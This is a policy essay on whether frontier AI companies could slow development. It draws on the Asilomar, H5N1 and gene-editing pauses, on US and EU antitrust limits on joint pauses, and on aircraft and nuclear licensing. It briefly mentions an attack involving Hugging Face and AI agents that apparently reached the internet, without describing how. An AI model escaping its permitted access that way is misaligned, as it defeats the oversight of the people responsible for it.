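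The physicists withheld their results but continued their research, which sped up once the government began to pay for it. Their example is therefore better evidence about keeping discoveries from a rival than about slowing down. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the US was working on a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

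In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different species. They had learned to copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one of his own experiments in 1971 after a colleague objected.

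In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew roughly when they could argue for resuming the experiments.

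Many scientists protested the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No inspectors checked, so this means only that no violation came to light. The pause lasted just seven months, and researchers could continue other kinds of recombinant DNA research, although the letter calling for the pause asked them to think carefully before using animal genes.

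About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers proposed letting most work resume, with precautions matched to its risk. The riskiest permitted experiments would need a laboratory with airlocks and showers, and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, proposed that scientists still defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

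The evening before the vote, lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and that government agencies might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that this warning strengthened their resolve to agree among themselves. The next day only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

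The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Detailed guidelines followed in 1976. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the US and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, so they worked without an act of Congress. NIH began to relax them in late 1978, as evidence grew that the risks were small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore probably did not prevent a disaster, but it had few drawbacks and gave scientists time to agree on precautions.

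The rules came under more strain once people saw that the technique could make money. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that in November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on methods developed by Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had also signed the letter. In early 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

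Boyer's own company, Genentech, found a legal way around the rules, which mainly restricted copying natural genes from animals. Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene artificially and won the race in 1978. Yi argues that the result might have been different without Asilomar. A cap on computing power could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms instead of slowing them down.

The NIH rules did not bind companies that paid for their own research, but local law could. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a ban, Harvard and MIT paused some of their experiments at the city council's request, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. The council then let the work resume under rules that were slightly stricter than NIH's and also applied to companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the biotechnology company Biogen had to negotiate with the city in 1982 before it could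 grow altered bacteria on a larger scale.

### Bird flu and the US funding pauses

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Kawaoka and Fouchier sent their papers to Nature and Science, whose editors asked a US government advisory board to review them, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

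In January 2012 Kawaoka, Fouchier and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that they extended the pause as the debate continued and ended it after a year. They said some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close. The Los Angeles Times article *Controversial bird flu research to resume* reports that the researchers would restart only in countries with clear safety rules, which did not yet include the US, the largest funder of flu research.

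No reports of violations emerged during the pause on modified H5N1 research, which lasted six times as long as planned. But the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume them. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* lists Kawaoka and Fouchier among the signers of the letter ending the pause.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The pause covered more viruses than the 2012 pause and lasted three times as long, and the researchers could not end it themselves.

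But the government had paused only its own funding, so laboratories with other funding could continue. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. He also told them to propose ways to control research that received no federal money.

### Editing the genes of future children

Gene editing shows what can happen when scientists share a norm but have no way to check that everyone follows it. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, were among the scientists who warned in March 2015 against rushing to edit human embryos, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”*. An international summit that December declared it irresponsible to make genetic changes that children would inherit until the method was safe and society broadly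 accepted it. Congress also barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials of such changes.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The norm against implanting edited embryos seems to have restrained almost everyone else, but the punishment came after the births, when nobody could reverse the changes to the girls' genes.

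### What six earlier cases have in common

Loke looked for conditions that make private groups more likely to restrain a dangerous technology. He or she collected 20 examples from the internet, books and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private groups led the effort, whether it addressed harm to outsiders, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven seemed similar enough to AI, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful of the remaining six.

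Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

1. **Salient risk.** Events have made the danger seem real, as the war did for Fermi's colleagues.
2. **Threat of regulation.** Researchers expect the government to act if they do not.
3. **A small field.** Szilard could contact most of the important physicists himself.
4. **Gatekeepers.** Journals or large customers can shut out people who ignore the rules.
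5. **Respected scientists.** Well-known researchers support the effort, even if others oppose it.

Loke also found that governments usually turned the private rules into official ones. After the war, Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, and NIH made following the Asilomar statement a condition of funding. The US government later published guidance on screening DNA orders.

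Loke acknowledges that the scores are subjective, that many of the cases come from biology, and that six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The successful cases had nearly all five factors, so it is unclear which were necessary. Szilard's campaign succeeded without any threat of regulation, since the government had left the matter to the scientists. Loke also began with cases in which someone had tried to organise restraint, which leaves out dangerous technologies where the same conditions existed but nobody tried. The factors concern whether an effort gets started, not whether it lasts.

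The frontier AI companies have most of these advantages. The Hugging Face attack drew attention to the risk, the field has few leading companies, and many respected researchers want the ability to slow down. The threat of regulation is weaker while Trump is president. The companies most clearly lack a gatekeeper.

### Who could be the gatekeeper in AI?

Scientists who joined these moratoria risked losing time, grants and credit for discoveries. The Asilomar statement noted that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, whereas AI companies already earn billions of dollars from their models and need more to pay for the next ones. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work for newer controversies, partly because of economic self-interest.

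The people who voted at Asilomar could stop their own experiments, but most of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter cannot stop a training run. They could refuse to work on it, but that would slow a company less as AI takes over more of the research.

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives more reason for hope about restraint in general. It lists many technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to radiological weapons, and argues that people underestimate how often this happens because technologies that nobody built are easy to forget. But it finds that AI mostly lacks the features that made restraint easier, such as a long period of development without profitable products, a single institution in control and strong public dislike. Public opinion may be changing, since a majority supported a pause in the poll that Austin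 cites.

A gatekeeper for AI would need to control something developers cannot do without, and be able to withhold it without losing much itself. Breit's journals met both conditions, because physicists needed them to get credit for discoveries and an editor lost little by delaying a paper. Journals don't have this power over AI companies, which can earn money from a discovery without publishing it.

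Chip makers and cloud providers meet only the first condition, because the developers are such good customers, and Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer. Investors also have great leverage over companies that spend so much, but they would be asking for a delay in the growth they had paid for. Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could buy only from developers that kept to an agreement. They would lose little by doing so as long as one good supplier complied, and drug companies put similar pressure on DNA makers. But customers see finished products, so they could more easily insist on testing than notice a company improving its models too quickly in private.

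A government could come closest to NIH's role. Its AI contracts probably matter less to a frontier developer than NIH grants do to a university laboratory, so threatening to cancel them might not be enough. Requiring permission to run very large training clusters would give it more leverage and would also cover companies that never sought public money. The companies could still write the first version of the rules, as the scientists did at Asilomar, but a company that broke them would lose the computing power it needs to train its next model.

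## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on a slowdown?

AI companies that agree with one another to slow down, even for the sake of safety, risk breaking American antitrust law, which has restricted agreements between competitors since 1890. A company may slow down on its own, and Congress may order every company to slow down. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 did not face this risk because they were not competing for customers.

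### Why limits on output are usually illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Judges assess most agreements under the rule of reason. Whoever brings the case must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can answer that it also had benefits, such as a better product. They may still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

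A few types of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, mainly those that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Once a court finds that competitors made such an agreement, they lose, however good their reasons were. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Competition law groups limits on output with price fixing because they have much the same effect. If all the mills in a region agree to produce a fifth less flour, bakers bid against each other for what is left and the price rises, even though the mills never agreed on a price. Under an AI slowdown, customers could buy as many answers as before from existing models, but they would wait longer for better models. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could still treat an agreed slowdown as a limit on output, because competitors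 would be restricting the quality or pace of what they produce. The firm thinks a court would look very differently at companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on how many college football games could appear on television, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the limit down. AI companies could draw only a weak comparison with a sports league if they argued that they too need common rules before they can offer a safe product, because each already sells frontier models without any such agreement.

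### A safety defence that failed

The closest precedent for a safety defence is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

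The Supreme Court rejected the society's defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", without deciding whether the fear was justified. It reasoned that Congress had already judged, in passing the Act, that competition leads to better goods and services. The Court said an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law.

AI companies defending a slowdown would similarly argue that competition between them is itself the danger. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026) doubts that judges would accept this argument. But he thinks a court might be more charitable towards a monitored pause that began only after a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. Such a pause would also be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered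 every project, however simple.

Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition. A company can argue that customers get a more reliable model, but a lower risk of human extinction is not a competitive benefit in the usual sense. One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the engineers' case might forbid courts and officials to weigh safety against lost competition at all. The expert also worried that if courts and officials accepted safety as a justification, they would soon have to consider many other social and economic goals.

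### One pause under four arrangements

Suppose a new model fails a test of its hacking ability, and the three leading developers all stop training similar models for 90 days. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed the legal risk of each of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. Depending on the version, the 90-day pause could be lawful or possibly criminal.

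A company that decides for itself to stop runs little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. For example, one developer might stop after its model fails, and its rivals might read about it and stop too. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour does not by itself show a conspiracy. But in a stag hunt, each company wants to know what the others will do before it stops. If executives privately assure one another that they will stop, a court can infer an agreement from their calls and emails.

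Keeping a promise in OpenAI's charter could violate competition law. The charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

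Under the shared-auditor version, each developer has a contract only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products, as it would under a joint limit. Courts have inferred agreements between competitors from separate dealings before. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, asking them to restrict cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred from their response that the distributors had agreed with one another. An independent auditor that applied objective tests and had no discretion would help the AI companies argue for the rule of reason, though they might still lose.

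A formal joint agreement carries the most legal risk because it would put in writing a promise between competitors to stop developing products, which a court could condemn as illegal per se. Judges also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that resumed training after 30 days might never have to pay the agreed penalty.

A statute that required the 90-day pause would avoid the antitrust problem, but only for what it required. If it required 60 days and the companies agreed on 90, they would have to defend the other 30.

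Encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement between rivals from competition law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have protected them, since Congress had not authorized it. This matters for the White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies promised to meet and set standards. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) notes that the government invited the companies to regulate themselves without giving them any immunity. They can probably discuss audits at those meetings, but a limit on pace agreed there would have no more legal protection than one agreed elsewhere.

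### Why a credible pause is easy to prosecute

A private pause works only if each company can be sure that the others have stopped, so it needs firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and consequences for breaking the terms. Felstead observes that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding between chief executives would be harder to prove in court, but it would give companies little reason to stop training.

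Monthly compliance reports sent from one company to another, for instance, might give each company the confidence in the others that players need in a stag hunt, but they would be strong evidence for anyone suing the companies under competition law.

Companies can partly avoid the competition law problem by publishing information instead of exchanging it. Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. If the evaluators publish what they see, every developer can learn that a rival has stopped a training run and decide separately how to respond. But such a report does not commit the rival to keep the run stopped, and it carries no penalty if the rival restarts it.

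### American car makers and smog

Competitors have coordinated a technical slowdown before, and the US government objected that it prolonged air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. It alleged that since 1953 the companies had treated pollution control as a joint project in which none would get ahead of the others. It said they had shared patents royalty-free, agreed not to compete in publicizing their discoveries, and agreed on dates before which none would install a new device.

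According to the government, the car makers could have fitted all new cars with a device to reduce crankcase fumes for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent suppliers, and this approval made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The car makers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

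The companies settled the case in the autumn of 1969. They admitted nothing and, because it was a civil case, paid no fine. The court order barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls. It also required them to give others royalty-free licenses to the patents they had shared.

The companies presented their joint research as a sensible way to attack a common problem, and it could have been one. The government complained that it removed the reward for being first. If one car maker had fitted a cleaner engine, regulators could have demanded the same from the rest. The pact protected every member from that risk and harmed the people who breathed the exhaust.

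### The European diesel case

On July 8, 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a similar agreement. The two groups and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. From 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills and how much fluid it would use on average. A car with a larger tank could have cleaned its exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had assured one another that they would not compete by doing so.

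Volkswagen's share of the fine was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part. The decision did not concern the software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing customers, so it reduced the fines by a fifth. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

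The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could follow the same distinction. Agreeing on a common test or a form for reporting incidents would be like agreeing on the filler neck. Agreeing not to exceed the common safety standard would repeat what the German companies did. A joint standard should therefore be a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

Both car cases show that rivals can coordinate technical work in great detail for years. They are weaker evidence that rivals would keep to a slowdown of AI, because a car maker that honoured the pact saved money on equipment few buyers asked for, whereas an AI company would give up improvements that customers want. An AI slowdown would also have a different purpose, since the car makers held back technology that protected outsiders and the AI companies would hold back technology that may endanger them. But a court or regulator would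 have to establish whether an AI agreement was holding back dangerous technology or protective technology, especially if it slowed work on safety along with work on capabilities.

### What European law would say about AI

The European rule is more explicit about a technical slowdown than the American one. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". It applies to American companies if their agreement affects the European market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine is 3%, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion for agreeing with its rivals to slow down, compared with $1.5 billion for violating the AI Act.

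The article also allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, provided it gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. AI companies could argue that safer models count as progress. The EU's special rules for joint research fit a slowdown less well. Under the regulation that Felstead quotes, such research is expected to benefit consumers partly through "a quicker launch" of new products, whereas a slowdown is meant to delay launches.

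### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver allowing them. The waiver's scope is unclear. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond comparing safety tests. Koenig reported that by October the companies were asking for something broader. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned the idea.

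The Justice Department also has no power to grant a "waiver." It can decline to sue, but states, customers and competitors can still bring their own cases. According to Mondaq's analysis, an agency can explain how it interprets an existing exemption but cannot create a new one, which only Congress can do.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said on September 17 that the administration was considering updating its 2014 cybersecurity statement. By then, none of the frontier developers had accepted his offer to meet, although they were already talking to each other. OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared their safety work to airlines helping one another.

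The Justice Department and the FTC are also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the previous version, which dated from 2000. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC chairman and a prominent critic of an AI exemption, voted against the withdrawal. According to Felstead, several submissions to the current review ask the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI companies.

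Congress has passed two laws that protect some cooperation. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that judges will assess joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit plaintiffs to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. It would cover a joint laboratory for testing models, but not an agreement to stop training them.

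The act also covers organisations that develop standards. It could protect the planned Standards Authority if the Authority gave outsiders a fair say in its decisions, but it would not protect the companies that took part.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 creates a true exemption from antitrust law for exchanging information about cyber threats for security purposes. OpenAI could perhaps use it to warn competitors about how its agents reached the internet, but the Act does not address the speed of development.

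| | What it can protect | Who could still sue | Would it cover a limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidelines or the 2014 statement** | Sharing technical information, joint testing | States, customers and competitors | Not as written in 2014 |
| **Justice Department review of a specific plan** | The plan described in the request | States, customers and competitors | Possibly |
| **Cooperative research act** | Joint research, some standards work | Anyone, but often for lower damages | No |
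| **2015 cybersecurity act** | Sharing information about cyber threats | Nobody, for sharing that qualifies | No |
| **A law requiring a slowdown** | Obeying the required limit | Nobody under antitrust law | Yes |

Felstead suggests amending the cooperative research act to cover output limits that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The limits would be public, temporary and open to review, and only specific dangers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, could justify them. The amendment would suit a 90-day pause after a failed test much better than a general agreement to halve the rate of progress, which has no single trigger and no obvious end.

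### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first court test began on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

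Legal 500 explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies the same day as acceptance. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They complain that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

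On the public evidence, the companies have a strong defense. The public replies to Amodei promised nothing specific, and the four men may not have meant the same thing by slowing down. Such vague replies made a weak plan for coordination, but they help the companies in court. The July letter asked the government to act, and since the 1960s the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask for government action. Private messages could weaken this defense if they show that the companies exchanged firmer assurances.

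The damages could be large. Suppose customers pay the four companies $100 billion in a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their purchases worth 2% less. The loss would be $2 billion, which the law would triple to $6 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from a single company. But the 2% would be hard to prove, because nobody can easily price a model that a company did not build.

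So far the reported disputes have been about procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. In mid-November the judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

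### Do the companies need an exemption?

Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, agrees with Jonathan Kanter that AI companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety, Legal 500 reports. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also opposed an exemption, but many thought that official guidance would help. Several thought the Justice Department could provide it by reviewing a specific plan. One preferred guidance partly because it is easier to change than a law that new technology has made obsolete.

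Felstead replies that legal uncertainty can stop companies from doing things that a court would eventually allow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models that were already public. He suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been one reason for this limit. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep a rival away from an unreleased model, so the example doesn't show how much the law matters.

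The two sides of the argument over an exemption disagree less than it seems, because they are often discussing different kinds of cooperation. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and the sharing of threat information lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation. Felstead's view is similar. The companies' recent behaviour also fits this view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed common standards for months despite the legal uncertainty, but have not announced a joint limit on the pace of development.

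Competition law cannot explain everything the companies have left undone. It doesn't prevent Anthropic from deciding on its own to wait 90 days, instead of 14, before it uses a new model to improve the next one. A company that blames antitrust law for the absence of a slowdown should be able to name a specific agreement it would sign if the law allowed.

The companies could find out by asking the Justice Department to review such an agreement. They might submit a 90-day pause with a published trigger, an independent auditor and no discussion of prices or customers. If the department said it would not sue and the companies still did not sign, their main obstacle would probably be commercial. If it refused to say that, the claim that existing law is sufficient would look much weaker, at least for a slowdown. A favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits, so the San Francisco case also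 matters. If the judge lets it proceed on the basis of an essay and a few public replies, company lawyers will become more cautious about much smaller steps.

Congress could remove the doubt by amending the cooperative research act, but the amendment would only allow companies to make an agreement, and Meta could still refuse to join.

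## How well national regulators have controlled other industries

Unlike a private agreement, a licensing law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. In the US, companies need federal permission to carry passengers in a new type of airliner, run a nuclear power plant or sell a new medicine, and some bills in Congress would require similar permission for frontier AI models. Regulators have held this power over all three industries for decades, and have at times been too lenient and at times too strict.

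### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop an aircraft at several points. A manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply to a new design. It then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them, and the FAA issues a type certificate. The factory needs a separate certificate, and so does each aircraft it builds. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order airlines to repair it, or can ground every aircraft of that type.

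Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide between 1968 and 1977. From 2018 to 2022 it was about one in 13.7 million. Certification doesn't account for all of the improvement, because engines and navigation also got better and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Its effect is also hard to measure, because no country has flown large airliners without a regulator. The regulator's clearest contribution is probably that, after one crash, it can order all airlines to fix the same part by a set date.

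Certification takes years, though the delay it adds is hard to estimate. Boeing applied to certify its 737 MAX in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017, but spent much of that time designing and building the aircraft.

Aviation companies urged Congress to pass the first federal aviation law in 1926 because they thought the public would not fly without safety rules. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

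### How the FAA came to certify the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people the following March.

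The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. It authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, so that it doesn't have to examine every part itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorized employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 another authorized employee agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

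In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

Boeing was under pressure to compete with the A320neo, a new aircraft from its European rival Airbus, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a company survey that year, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing. In a later survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

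Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records. According to Good Morning America, the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules, which would mean that the rules were inadequate.

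Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, which is only partly right because Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the aircraft. The case shows that a licensing law may not be enough, since a regulator can have full legal power and still depend on the company for the facts.

The FAA was also slow to use its power after the first crash. It did not ground the 737 MAX until three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. It then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The cap is a rare example of a regulator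 directly limiting an industry's pace, although it applied to production and not to the design of new aircraft.

### Why the US stopped ordering nuclear plants

A company that wanted a nuclear plant in the 1970s needed a federal permit to build it and a federal licence to run it. Unusually, this system existed before the industry did, because the technology came out of a government weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the licences, also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Congress ended this conflict of interest in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over the licensing. The operators' own institute came later and added inspections by other companies.

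US nuclear plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars, and took less than eight years to build. Those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100 per kilowatt and took 11 years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

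The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) presents the case that the regulator caused the rise in nuclear construction costs. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and many changes applied to plants already under construction. Workers sometimes had to remove finished work, which disrupted the crews around them. The article cites a 1980 study that found new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176%.

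Other studies put less of the blame on the regulator. The Energy Information Administration could not separate the effects of new rules and bad management, because both lengthened construction. But it found that utilities managing their own projects built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. All faced the same federal regulator, so something other than regulation must explain much of that gap.

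Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside a plant after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff and procedures that interfered with construction, another 30% to redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to other causes of worse performance on site, such as missing tools and low morale. Some of the redesign was also for safety, so regulation's full share may be above 30%. But the containment building accounted for only 3% to 4% of a plant's direct and indirect costs, so these shares may not hold for the rest of the plant.

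Demand for new plants was also falling. Growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to about 3% later in the decade, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman 2011). By the early 1980s utilities had far more generating capacity than they needed, and interest rates had reached 20%. Koomey and Hultman also found that about 40% of all cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, and they repeated this finding in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Hultman and Koomey 2013). The accident therefore explains little about the early cancellations, but regulation may have contributed to them, since the number of rules was already growing quickly.

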